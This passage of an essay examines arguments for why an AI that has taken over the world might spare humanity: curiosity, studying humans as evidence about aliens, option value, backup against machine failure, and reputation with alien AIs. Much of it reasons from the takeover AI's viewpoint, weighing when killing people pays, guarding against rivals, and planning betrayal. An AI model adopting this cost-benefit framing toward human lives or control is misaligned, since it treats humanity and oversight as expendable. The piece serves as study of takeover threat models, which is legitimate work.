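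Overall, he predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, learn what it could from simulations and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. This prediction depends on how well scans and simulations could replace living people, but the rest of his case does not.

Mowshowitz, another blogger, made a similar criticism of the 2026 interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He argued that it is not enough for people to be more interesting than rocks, because an AI that wants as much interest as possible will compare people with everything else it could make. If identical robots are boring, it can make them different from each other. Schmidhuber's theory partly supports Musk, since an AI that would learn nothing from the billionth copy of a robot has a reason to prefer variety, but the theory doesn't explain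 why the AI would choose to get that variety from people.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about minds in particular. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement's page on fascination, they allow that a superintelligence might build other minds to study or interact with. But they argue that for almost any set of values, humans would not be the most fascinating minds possible, and the AI could find a more interesting use for their matter and energy. If something like humans did turn out to be the most fascinating thing possible, they think the outcome would probably be horrible.

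An AI whose final goal was compression progress might not need minds. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, describes machines that expand a short number, called a seed, into a long stream of data that looks random. When a machine reveals its seed, the AI can suddenly replace the whole stream with a very short description. A million-bit stream grown from a 256-bit seed would give the AI a reward of nearly a million bits, and it could repeat this as fast as it could build the machines. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. This scheme seems to satisfy the formula, as long as the compressing program doesn't know the seed beforehand. Schmidhuber's paper mentions a natural example, the digits of pi, which look random although a short program can produce all of them.

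This teaches the AI nothing about the world, but it only counts as cheating under a human idea of what curiosity is for, and it is very hard to train an AI to have exactly that idea. Reinforcement learning rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and many different goals can produce the rewarded behaviour. In Alexander's example, an AI passes every test of curiosity by exploring Mayan ruins and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but it actually wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it destroys the solar system, because it can know everything about an empty one. Mowshowitz noted that the question Musk wants an AI to ask, where humanity will go, is also easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

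A takeover AI's training has already failed to produce the goals its developers wanted, so it is risky to count on the AI having the kind of curiosity Musk had in mind. If it has some other kind, it may value people no more than it values a machine with a hidden seed.

### Why people could still be worth studying

These objections are weaker if the AI wants information in order to make decisions. Such an AI gains nothing from a machine that reveals a seed, or from making humanity's future easy to predict by ending it, because neither improves its other decisions. It also can't always design a better mind to study, because it couldn't learn from an invented mind what evolution produced on Earth or what sort of beings created the AI itself. An AI trained on human writing might not fully understand its own goals, and the people whose writing shaped them could help it work out where those goals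 came from. People might also be evidence about civilisations elsewhere.

An AI could learn a great deal from people. By Schmidhuber's rough figures, a brain has 10 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, and each connection can store at most 6 bits. If half of that capacity holds memories, one person stores up to 300 trillion bits, and 10 billion people store up to 3×10²⁴. Most of this must be repetition, since people have similar bodies and share languages and much of their history. But each person has memories and habits that no one else has, and an AI couldn't be sure which of these would matter to it until it had examined them.

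An AI that killed everyone might also never be able to recreate them, because people are the product of billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of history that nobody recorded in full. If it spared them and later regretted it, it could still build the robots it went without. This argument is the best part of Musk's reply to Patel. It requires only that the AI could still learn something useful from people that it could not learn more easily from anything else, not that people be the most interesting thing in the universe.

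Some of that knowledge might come only from people who live more or less normally. An AI could learn about anatomy by dissecting people, and about their behaviour in captivity by keeping them in tanks. But to learn how languages change or why states collapse when no one is directing them, it would have to observe a society without interfering, perhaps for centuries, because any experiment it ran on that society would spoil the data. This reason would protect far more people than a need for laboratory specimens, and it would favour something like the chimpanzees' nature reserve.

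However, a takeover would already have spoiled much of that data, because people who know that an AI has seized power no longer live in a society that nobody directs. The AI could try to hide the takeover, or study only isolated communities that had not noticed it. But it would also need to stop people from building a rival AI, and guarding them and controlling every computer would disturb their behavior further. Giving people more freedom would improve the data but increase the risk that they build a rival.

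An AI that had learned from most of what people have written would also know a great deal about them before it took power. It might start several rows down the table, with the most valuable questions already answered. Living people would then have to supply what the written record leaves out, such as how their bodies and brains work in detail, what they do when nobody is writing it down, and what their descendants will do next.

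## Human history as evidence about other civilisations

An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet AIs built by other species. It has never observed those species, but humans are one example of a species that evolved, developed technology and built an AI. Studying them could help it make better guesses about how many rivals exist and what they want. Those guesses would affect how fast to expand, what share of its resources to put into defence and whether to try to bargain.

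This reasoning matters only if rivals are a realistic possibility. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the economist Robin Hanson described a future community of expanding civilisations, each of which would hear about and even meet thousands of others. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* adds that on Hanson's model humanity may be early, so an AI that sees no other civilisations today could still meet rivals later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more doubtful, writing in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that it is very far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilisations. But an AI that thought rivals unlikely might still prepare for them, because a single strong rival could take a large share of the galaxies the AI wanted.

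There also has to be some link between a species and what its AI wants. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, uses such a link for a different purpose. He proposes building an AI that would give alien AIs some influence over it, and he looks for ways to pick out the ones most likely to be friendly to humans. Possible criteria include how long an alien AI's biological civilisation took to get from some evolutionary or historical milestone to AI, and whether it built its AI by imitating a brain or by evolving programs. If such facts are evidence about an alien AI's preferences, a takeover AI could use them to predict its rivals.

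Developers might try to prevent an AI from thinking about any of this. *Distant SIs*, a page on the alignment website Arbital, suggests designing the first advanced AI not to think about aliens, because modelling a hostile alien mind could be dangerous. The page acknowledges that this would rule out a question the AI would otherwise naturally consider. Christiano replied there that the danger didn't concern him. Without such a restriction, an AI that planned to expand would probably come to the question by itself.

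### The 2012 exchange

The fullest debate about this idea took place on LessWrong, under Sotala's request *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*. One participant claimed that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve and simulate their history and study their own origins intensely, to understand what kinds of aliens they might meet, and that people would therefore survive as objects of study. The participant thought this was true even of an AI that wanted only as many gold atoms as possible, but did not claim it for all superintelligences, or even for 99% of those likely to be built.

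One reply accepted the motive but expected it to take up only a tiny portion of an interstellar civilisation's resources, and doubted that the people being studied would live long or well. An AI would gain fewer insights, and especially fewer it could act on, from each further unit of resources it put into modelling aliens.

Another participant asked why any of this required keeping people alive for long. One generation is a very short time for an AI, they said, and seemed likely to provide more than enough data. Someone answered that a powerful AI would simulate its history down to individual human minds. The questioner objected that this treated simulated people as equivalent to living ones, a position that could be defended but that nobody had argued for.

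A defender of the original claim put the timescale at billions of years instead. The defender argued that the AI's survival could depend on knowing what aliens it might meet, and that humans were a source of evidence about them that would be difficult to exhaust. A critic replied that keeping humans would also have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of. The critic added that AIs that replaced humans might be better evidence about aliens, since AIs can be much more diverse. The defender answered that history cannot be replaced once lost, but admitted to not being overwhelmingly confident.

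The critic then proposed four other sources of evidence. The table lists the claimed advantage of each and a limitation not made explicit in the exchange.

| Source | Claimed advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and their history | They exist anyway, so studying them takes few extra resources | They come from the same planet and the same species |
| Specially designed life forms | The AI can test hypotheses instead of only reading history | They don't show what evolution tends to produce |
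| Existing non-human life | It may reveal as much about biological evolution as humans do | No other species on Earth has built an AI |
| Simulated or newly raised humans | The AI can run experiments and try many scenarios | They don't show how other species differ from humans |

The defender conceded that human history would matter less after the AI had met advanced aliens, but thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Until then, an AI that studied only non-human life would miss some of the most interesting parts of its own origins. The defender also expected AIs to preserve much of the ecosystem, and did not object to experiments that created living humans.

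The critic was right that people have to be worth the resources they use. But the AI could use all four alternatives and still keep people, because improving its prospects by about one part in 60 billion would make up for a month's delay.

A separate forum discussion considered how small this improvement could be. One participant suggested that an AI might see a tiny chance that no model of humans could fully match real ones, and that this could be enough reason to keep people alive because they use so few resources. Another replied that killing humanity might bring a newly emerging AI a larger benefit by raising its chance of not being stopped. This makes the argument from alien rivals weakest when the AI is most dangerous to people, because the risk of being switched off is then more urgent than rivals in space.

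### How much one case can teach

Suppose a takeover AI wants to know in what share of AI-building civilisations the AI escapes its makers' control. An AI that stayed under control would pursue roughly what its makers wanted, while one that escaped might want almost anything. Before considering any case, the AI treats every share *f* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate is 50%. It then counts its own takeover as one case. Bayes' rule weights each possible share by the probability it gave to what happened:

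p(f | one takeover) = 2f

The average of *f* under this new distribution is 2/3, so the estimate rises from 50% to 67%. More generally, after *s* takeovers in *n* independent cases, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a second civilisation had also lost control, the estimate would rise to 75%, and if it had kept control, the estimate would return to 50%.

One case therefore makes a considerable difference. But the AI gets this information by taking over, before it has studied anyone. Learning every detail of the takeover would still leave it with one case.

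Details help if they reveal something that other species might share. Suppose the AI wants to know how reliably the average AI-building species keeps agreements with strangers. It is uncertain about that average, about how far humans differ from it, and about how accurately any one study measures humans. Take each of these uncertainties to have a variance of 1 (variance is a standard measure of spread), and assume that all the errors are independent and follow bell curves. After *n* studies of humans, the remaining variance in the AI's estimate of the average is

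1 / (1 + 1/(1 + 1/n)) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

| Studies of humans | Remaining variance | Reduction from the latest study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.000025 |

However many times the AI studies humans, the remaining variance never falls below 0.5, because studying humans alone can't reveal how typical they are. One study of humans and one equally rough study of a second species would reduce the variance to exactly 0.5, the limit it would approach with endless studies of humans.

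The result depends on how much AI-building species differ from each other. If the standard deviation between species were a tenth as large, complete knowledge of humans would remove 99% of the AI's uncertainty about the average, but if it were ten times as large, only 1%. Humans are therefore very good evidence about alien AIs if evolution and technology push most species along similar paths, and poor evidence if small accidents decide the outcome. Human history alone can't show which of these is true.

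A very capable AI would also need fewer studies to learn most of what it could. In the story *That Alien Message*, the stars flicker in a pattern that transmits about half a megabyte of data. Physicists and cryptographers then work on the message for years and narrow the explanations to two main models. An AI that had already learned from most human writing might soon have only questions about how other species differ from humans.

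*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says that technologically mature superintelligent AIs have no instrumental use for humanity's future. This is plausible for an AI that has already learned what humans can teach it about aliens, but less so for one that has just taken over and has not yet explored other planets.

### The Fermi paradox

It is harder for an AI to estimate how common rivals are, because it will observe at least one AI, itself, whether AIs arise on one planet in a thousand or one in a trillion. Philosophers would disagree about whether its existence is still evidence that AIs are common.

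Turchin thinks an AI could learn more by simulating the human past. He connects this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody sees aliens in a universe with so many stars. One possible explanation is that AIs almost never arise. Another is that they often arise but then perish or stop expanding, in which case a new AI might do the same. He argues that an AI cannot predict its own fate, or how aliens might judge its actions, until it knows the explanation.

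He proposes that the AI run many simulations of human history to estimate how probable its own development was, and use them to model the types of alien AI it might meet. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* describes why such simulations would appeal to researchers in general. If they obeyed the laws of nature and let researchers change the starting conditions, they could give better answers about what would have happened under different conditions, and how probable those answers are.

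For instance, an AI might run 10,000 histories that start in 1900 with small differences. If AI appears in 9,000 of them, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But if the simulated people are slightly too cooperative or too reckless, the true figure might be 50%, and more runs would only make the AI more confident in the wrong answer. Living people would let it check whether its simulated people behaved realistically. This supports Turchin's warning that destroying humans early could make the simulations harder.

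Even a perfect simulation of human history would answer only part of the question. If the AI initially thinks that between 1% and 100% of species like humans go on to build an AI, learning the exact figure would narrow its estimate of how common AIs are by a factor of 100 at most. Bostrom says the uncertainty about how common alien AIs are spans a great many orders of magnitude. In one of his examples, intelligent life is so rare that only one in 10²⁰⁰ regions the size of the observable universe contains a superintelligence. Most of this uncertainty is about how often life begins and becomes intelligent, and the AI could learn little about that from living people. Turchin himself says that a complete solution may require exploring the whole galaxy.

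Hanson's work shows how much an AI could infer about other civilisations without living people. He estimates where those civilisations are from a few observable facts, including the date at which humanity appeared. If intelligence requires several steps that are each very unlikely in the time available, the chance of completing them all rises steeply with time. With six such steps, doubling the time makes success about 64 times as likely. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so humanity then looks surprisingly early. Hanson explains this by proposing that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for later arrivals. An AI could still check this reasoning after human extinction, using rocks, fossils and telescopes.

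### What the AI would lose if people died

If the AI killed everyone, it would still have their books, recordings and buildings. It would lose unrecorded memories, any further development of human culture, and the chance to see how people respond to new situations.

The people who built the AI and the officials who dealt with them would probably have the most useful memories. They know which plans they rejected, which warnings they ignored and why they chose one way of training the AI over another. These details could help explain how a civilisation loses control of its AI. But the AI could interview everyone involved within a few years, and would then have no reason to keep them alive for their memories. This supports the view that one generation would be enough.

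A culture that is still developing can provide new information for much longer. But to predict aliens, the AI mainly needs to know what a species is like before and while it builds an AI, and culture that develops under an AI's rule is weaker evidence of that. The AI could instead raise isolated groups who knew nothing of the takeover and let them develop technology again. This would show how far the outcome depended on accidents of history, but the people would still be human, and running the experiment to the end would produce a rival AI.

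The chance to see how people respond to new situations would be harder to replace. Some rivals may be AIs that still serve the species that built them, and no historical record shows how an evolved species behaves when it meets an alien AI. A takeover AI could stage such a meeting and see whether people attacked, hid or offered to trade. It could repeat the test with different groups and different offers, including ones it thought of centuries after taking over. The results would show only how humans respond, and they would be useful only if the people believed the meeting was real.

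## Keeping people as a hedge against mistakes and breakdowns

An AI that sees no use for people today could be wrong about that. If it kills them and later finds that it needed them, it may have no way to get them back, whereas if it spares them, it can still kill them later. This gives even an indifferent AI a reason to wait, even if no one can name a particular use for people.

Two open letters to future AIs make this argument. Turchin advises the AI to put off every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe. He describes the loss of humanity as an opportunity cost of unknown size. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a shorter letter that drew on his. They point out that an AI planning to turn planet-sized masses into computers should expect to know far more later. They concede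 that keeping people alive uses resources, but ask whether the AI is sure that killing them and recreating them later would use fewer.

Both letters also include a fallback in case the AI must kill people. Turchin asks it to do so reversibly, for instance by freezing or scanning their brains, and the four authors ask it to make sure first that it could bring people back. One critic noted that the 2023 letter included no arithmetic on recreating people, and that conserving three-toed sloths does not take a billion of them. The critic thought a small breeding population would be a better hedge.

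### How option value works

Economists worked out the underlying reasoning in the 1970s, mostly with forests in mind. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average and compares the averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

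Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. Applied to a takeover AI, it works as follows. In the first period the AI kills people or spares them. It then learns something, written θ. In the second period it can choose again, but only if it spared people the first time. B is how well the second period goes by the AI's own standards, and E is an average, as before. The option value is

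OV = E[ max{ B(spare, θ), B(kill, θ) } ] − max{ E[B(spare, θ)], E[B(kill, θ)] }

The formula has the same form as the one for the value of information, but the AI gets this value only if people are still alive when the information arrives. Fisher shows that option value is never negative.

Suppose an AI's whole future is worth 1 million units (all the numbers here are made up). Keeping people alive through the first period takes 2 units of resources and carries a one in a million chance that they destroy the AI's future, which is an expected loss of 1 more unit. By the second period, the AI will know whether it has a use for people. There is a 1% chance that it does, in which case they are worth 1,000 units more than the best substitute. Keeping them alive through the second period takes another 20 units, counting both resources and risk.

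| Policy | No use found (99%) | Use found (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill people now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep people permanently | −23 | 977 | −13 |
| Keep people, then decide | −3 | 977 | 6.8 |

If the AI had to make a final decision now, it would kill people, because they bring in 10 units on average and keeping them permanently takes 23. If it can decide later, it spares them. The formula gives an option value of 9.8 units, which is 1% of the 980 units that people would be worth after subtracting their upkeep in the second period. Subtracting the 3 units of upkeep for the first period leaves a net gain of 6.8. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term "quasi-option value" only for this net gain.

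In this example, people are safe for the first period, but there is a 99% chance that the AI then kills them. Option value gives the AI a reason to delay killing people, but they survive beyond the delay only if the AI finds a use for them during it.

Economists' estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary factors, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before deciding was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the cleaner water. The theory is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. Later economists found that it can fail when a decision-maker can choose any amount, so greater uncertainty would not necessarily lead an AI to keep more people.

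For a patient AI with the universe to settle, the resources matter less than in the table. It would lose about one part in 60 billion of its future by waiting a month. If an unforeseen use for people would improve that future by one part in a million, a one in 60,000 chance of finding such a use would make up for the delay. But if sparing people also carried a one in a billion chance of losing everything, the AI would need about a one in 1,000 chance of finding the use.

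### When sparing people is irreversible too

All this assumes that the AI can still kill people later, which may not be true if they build a rival AI in the meantime. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet warms while they wait, and they can't undo that either.

In the example, suppose the chance that people destroy the AI's future during the first period is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. The expected loss from that risk rises from 1 unit to 10. By waiting, the AI would lose 12 units in total and gain 9.8, so it kills people at once.

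Turchin answers that the AI could make the risk as low as it liked. The critic of the 2023 letter, who wrote on the AI's side, partly agreed. The critic thought billions of free people on their home planet would be an unacceptable danger, but that the AI could safely keep a few thousand in a space habitat, because it could switch off their life support if they caused trouble. The AI would keep most of the option value, since it would still have living people if it found a use for them, and it could very easily kill them if it didn't.

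### The last smallpox stocks

Human governments have faced a similar choice, although what they did is no guide to what an AI would do. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over. According to The Independent, the WHO divided the remaining stocks equally between two laboratories, in Atlanta in the United States and Koltsovo in Russia.

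In 1996 the Assembly agreed that these stocks should be destroyed too, but it has put this off ever since. Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* explains that the delays were meant to give researchers time to develop new defences against the virus. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives 2029 as the latest date for the next review.

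Nobody in this dispute valued the virus for its own sake. The United States and Russia wanted to keep it for research, while several developing countries regularly pressed for its destruction, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, also wanted it destroyed. An escape from the stocks could bring the disease back, so the WHO inspects both laboratories, and it found them secure in 2023.

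Governments kept very little smallpox virus. A WHO research programme for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing 40 isolates (samples of virus from separate infections) at the Atlanta laboratory and 50 of the 88 unsequenced isolates at the Koltsovo laboratory. Those figures leave out samples the laboratories had already sequenced, but two collections in secure storage are still a tiny remnant of a disease that killed or maimed millions. Governments could keep the virus in case they needed it without letting anyone catch smallpox. An AI that wanted people only as a hedge could likewise keep very few of them.

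Destroying the smallpox samples has also become less final. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) points to advances in reading, editing and synthesising genomes. If a laboratory can rebuild the virus from its genetic sequence, destroying the samples no longer rules out future research or removes the danger. An AI that could rebuild people from records would similarly have less reason to keep any alive.

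### Mistakes about future uses

Someone who replied to the 2023 letter in the role of an indifferent AI agreed that option value was a reason to keep people alive, but only a temporary one. The AI would probably keep people in some form while it was unsure about them, because that would take few resources. But settling its strategy would be its top priority, and it would eventually be able to think of nearly everything. After that, people would survive only if they had a specific use.

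The systems theorist Francis Heylighen gives a reason to think the uncertainty would last. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that no agent can work out everything that might go wrong with its plans. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An AI that wanted to protect a paperclip factory from every obstacle would have to consider an endless list that includes rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Its remedies would also interfere with each other, since replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but allows rust.

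Heylighen uses this argument to dismiss the idea of an AI that pursues a single goal by eliminating every obstacle, including humanity. The same argument suggests that an AI that did take over would keep encountering surprises.

Endless uncertainty doesn't necessarily give the AI a reason to keep people alive. The OECD chapter notes that a delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the decision-maker's ignorance. But the AI would learn about a problem when it occurred, even without predicting it, and people could help only if they were still alive.

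People would also have to be able to help. Chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, so an AI could have a very good strategy long before it had a complete one. A surprise that defeated the AI would probably defeat people as well, unless their bodies or minds gave them an advantage that its machines lacked. Turchin thinks we can safely put people's total usefulness at 1% of all the resources an AI could have, but he offers no calculation. If he were right, people would be worth keeping even if they were quite dangerous.

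### Mistakes about its own goals

An AI might also be wrong about what it wants. Turchin warns it that its current goals may not be its real ones, that its creators know the correct version, and that if it kills them it will never learn what its real goals are. He also advises it not to alter their minds, since this could damage their understanding of its goals.

The 2023 letter describes two ways an AI could fail to know its own goals. Training might have given it goals it can't fully see, or it might have hidden some goals from itself so that no enemy could discover and exploit them. For instance, an AI that hated seeing a certain piece of text might delete its knowledge of that hatred to avoid blackmail. The letter asks the AI not to kill everyone until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

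These warnings matter little to an AI that knows what it wants. A paperclip maximiser that discovers its developers intended a different goal will still want paperclips. Similarly, people can learn that sexual desire evolved because it spreads genes and still not decide to have as many children as possible.

The argument works better if the AI's goal refers to something people know. An AI that wanted to carry out an instruction exactly as its author meant it would have a good reason to keep the author alive, at least until it had asked enough questions. The argument might also apply to an AI that had conflicting drives and expected to sort them out later. If such an AI saw a one in a million chance that killing people would turn out to destroy a thousandth of everything it wanted, the expected loss would be one part in a billion, as much as it would lose by waiting five years. But an AI that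 took this possibility seriously would be close to caring about people for their own sake, and so would not be entirely indifferent to them.

Even then, the argument directly protects only the people who built the AI, because most of humanity knows nothing about its goals. Turchin tries to extend the argument by telling the AI that all of humanity owns it, but the AI would have no obvious reason to believe him.

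He also worries about mistakes an AI could make when it rewrites itself. If people switched off a faulty AI, they would probably restart it with corrections, whereas a successor with faulty goals might never let anyone correct it. This is a good reason for the AI to improve itself slowly, but it is a reason to keep people as checkers only if they could spot faults in a mind far more capable than their own.

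### People as a backup for machines

Vinge's suggestion that people could rebuild the machines if all of them failed depends on how people differ from machines rather than on how intelligent they are. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* develops a similar idea. Its author, who had worked on the hardware in Google's data centres, thought that most people greatly underestimate how often computers break. The author also argued that no plan guarantees an AI's survival, because nobody can predict a chaotic world far ahead, so a kind of intelligence that faces very different risks might be a good hedge. People repair and copy themselves, and are made of some of the most abundant materials in the universe.

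Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought an earlier version of the argument counted against killing people suddenly, but not against gradually automating them away. One commenter listed three things that would have to be true for an AI to need human repair crews permanently: molecular nanotechnology is impossible, robots can't maintain the infrastructure, and nobody can engineer a creature that does maintenance much better than a human.

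Another commenter thought that ordinary spare parts would keep a computer cluster running for a decade without maintenance. The AI could leave many drives switched off until it needed them and store more than three copies of its data. Chips are the hardest parts to make, but they are less likely to fail than fans, spinning disks and capacitors.

Spare machines are much less useful against a fault they all share than against separate failures. If three machine systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing over some long period, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if there is also a one in a million chance of an error in their shared software disabling all three, adding more copies won't reduce that risk. If people would survive such a failure and have a one in ten chance of getting the machines running again, keeping them alive would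 save the AI, on average, one part in 10 million of its future. That is 6,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay.

These numbers are invented, but they show that people could be valuable as a backup even if they were not very good at it. But if every machine had failed, the guards would have failed too. People would be free for the first time since the takeover and would have little reason to restart the AI that had conquered them. If they built a new one instead, it would probably have different goals, so it would do little to help the old AI. Turchin himself notes that AIs built by different people from different data would not be the same.

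The AI could try to breed or train people to be loyal. A commenter on a similar proposal argued that people might rebel under too little control, but under too much they might lose the ability to improvise that made them useful in an emergency. The commenter suspected that sealed machines with plenty of spare capacity would be more reliable.

An AI might also keep humans for their perspectives, because people think differently from it. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, answers that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing AI minds, which could differ from each other far more than people do and would take less energy to run. Human input can also make an AI's results worse. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often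 do worse than the AI alone.

The chess and medical examples concern familiar tasks that the AI already does well. A backup is for the rare cases in which the main system is wrong, so it helps only if it wouldn't make the same mistake. Minds that an AI designs can be very different from each other and still share a mistake that the AI doesn't know it is making. The AI did not design people, but it learned from their writing, so it may share some of their mistakes. It could get more independent minds by letting them evolve without supervision, though those might be as dangerous to it as people are.

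People would still be useful to the AI even if it had a better backup. Suppose designed minds could recover from nine out of ten shared failures, and people could recover from one in ten of the failures that designed minds could not. Keeping people would still save the AI, on average, one part in 100 million of its future, which is 600 times the loss from a month's delay. But they would be worth keeping only if the chance of their destroying the AI was below about one in 100 million.

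### Whether tiny chances should count

Most of these arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite. Turchin accepts the comparison and tries to answer the usual objections to it.

One objection is that a sensible AI would ignore tiny chances of huge rewards, because otherwise anyone could manipulate it with promises. Turchin makes such a promise near the end of his letter, where he claims he can give any AI infinite utility if it spends part of its resources on benevolence. He adds that all future "simulation prophets" are phony, but an AI that acted on his promise would have just as much reason to obey the next person who promised it infinite utility for killing everyone.

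The AI could reject such promises without ignoring every small chance. An agent that ignored any danger with a chance below one in a million would ignore 1,000 separate dangers with a chance of one in 10 million each, although their combined chance is about one in 10,000. The AI could instead limit how much it thinks is at stake. If it measures every benefit as a share of its own future, no benefit can be larger than that whole future. A chance smaller than one in 60 billion could then never justify a month's delay, however large the promised benefit.

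Turchin also relies on the number of his arguments. If 40 independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being right, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one was. He thinks some have a much better chance, especially the argument that the AI is probably in a simulation. But many of his arguments share premises. If all 40 depended on a claim with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was right could not exceed 1%.

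The other objection is that tiny chances cancel out, since people might equally turn out to be useful or harmful in ways nobody has thought of. Turchin replies that the two possibilities aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still decide later whether to keep them or kill them. He also says that sparing people requires no action. That is wrong if the AI's industry would otherwise make the Earth unlivable, because the AI would then have to build shelters or slow down, but his first point still holds.

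Suppose there is a one in a million chance that people will turn out to be worth 1,000 units to the AI, and an equal chance that they will do 1,000 units of harm. If the AI had to commit now to either keeping people or killing them, the expected benefit and harm would cancel. If it can wait, and always sees the harm coming in time to kill people first, it keeps the benefit and avoids the harm, for an expected gain of 0.001 units. If half of the possible harm would come without warning, the gain falls to 0.0005 units. If all of it would, the gain is zero. The most likely source of sudden harm is a rival AI, which could take the AI's entire future and so do far more than 1,000 units of damage.

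## Reputation with other civilisations and AIs

An AI that expects to meet other powerful agents has a reason to want their trust. If those agents would judge it by how it treated the people who built it, even an indifferent AI might keep those people alive to protect its reputation. This reason applies even if people have no useful knowledge and do no work for the AI, as long as an agent whose cooperation it wants would eventually find out what happened to them.

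A forum essay that calls this policy "preserve progenitors" makes the fullest case for it. In its scenario, an alien civilisation or its AI meets an AI from Earth and knows almost nothing about it. If the AI from Earth had killed its makers, the aliens might take it for a ruthless maximiser that couldn't restrain itself or plan far ahead. They could refuse to trade with it, shut it out of alliances and deals to share resources, or attack it. If it had kept its makers alive, they might risk cooperating.

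After a takeover, people can no longer reward or punish the AI, so its treatment of them shows how it treats anyone at its mercy. An alien civilisation that expected to be the weaker party would care about this more than one that could defend itself. But observers might count the takeover itself against the AI, whatever it did next. Sparing people could show that the AI is restrained towards those it defeats, but not that it is loyal.

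### What sparing people would prove

Observers can't see directly whether an AI is trustworthy, so they need an action that a trustworthy AI would take and an untrustworthy one would not. Let *c* be the preservation cost, *V* what the AI would gain if others trusted it, and *q* the chance that someone sees the evidence and acts on it. Sparing people separates the two kinds of AI if

c(trustworthy) < q × V(trustworthy) and c(untrustworthy) > q × V(untrustworthy)

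These conditions could never both be true if trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs gave up the same amount by sparing people and gained the same amount from being trusted. For both to be true, sparing people has to be harder or less rewarding for the untrustworthy AI. But it may well be more rewarding, since an AI that plans to betray its partners can gain from their trust and then from the betrayal.

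An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year could be less willing to spare people than a patient AI, because it would lose far more from a month's delay and care almost nothing about meeting aliens 100 million years from now. Only the patient AI would spare people for the sake of that meeting. Aliens could therefore infer that it plans ahead, which is some reason to expect it to keep agreements that take a long time to benefit it. This wouldn't show that it was honest, because a patient AI that meant to betray them after a million years of trade would give up just as little by sparing people.

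The table shows how much an observer could learn in different cases. The observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the AI is trustworthy, and believes that 99% of trustworthy AIs spare their makers. All the numbers are invented.

| Untrustworthy AIs that spare their makers | Trust if the AI spared them | Trust if it killed them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 90% | 52% | 9% |
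| 99% | 50% | 50% |

Sparing people requires giving up so little that most untrustworthy AIs that worried about their reputation would do it, so the lower rows are probably closer to the truth. In the third row, sparing people hardly improves the AI's reputation, but killing them badly damages it, since very few trustworthy AIs would have refused to give up so little. In the last row, trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs behave alike, so the observer learns nothing from whether the AI spares people.

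The progenitors essay accepts that merely keeping humans alive may take too few of an AI's resources to be a useful signal, and compares it to a rich philanthropist spending a tiny fraction of a fortune on reputation. It suggests that an AI could send a stronger signal by treating its makers much more generously. This would help others judge which AIs to fear if the most dangerous ones found generosity harder. An AI that wants every galaxy it can get loses the full value of any galaxy it gives to people, while one that can meet most of its goals with a few galaxies loses very little.

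### When the AI might meet anyone

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates in detail when expanding civilisations would meet. In its model, "grabby" civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and keep expanding until they meet each other.

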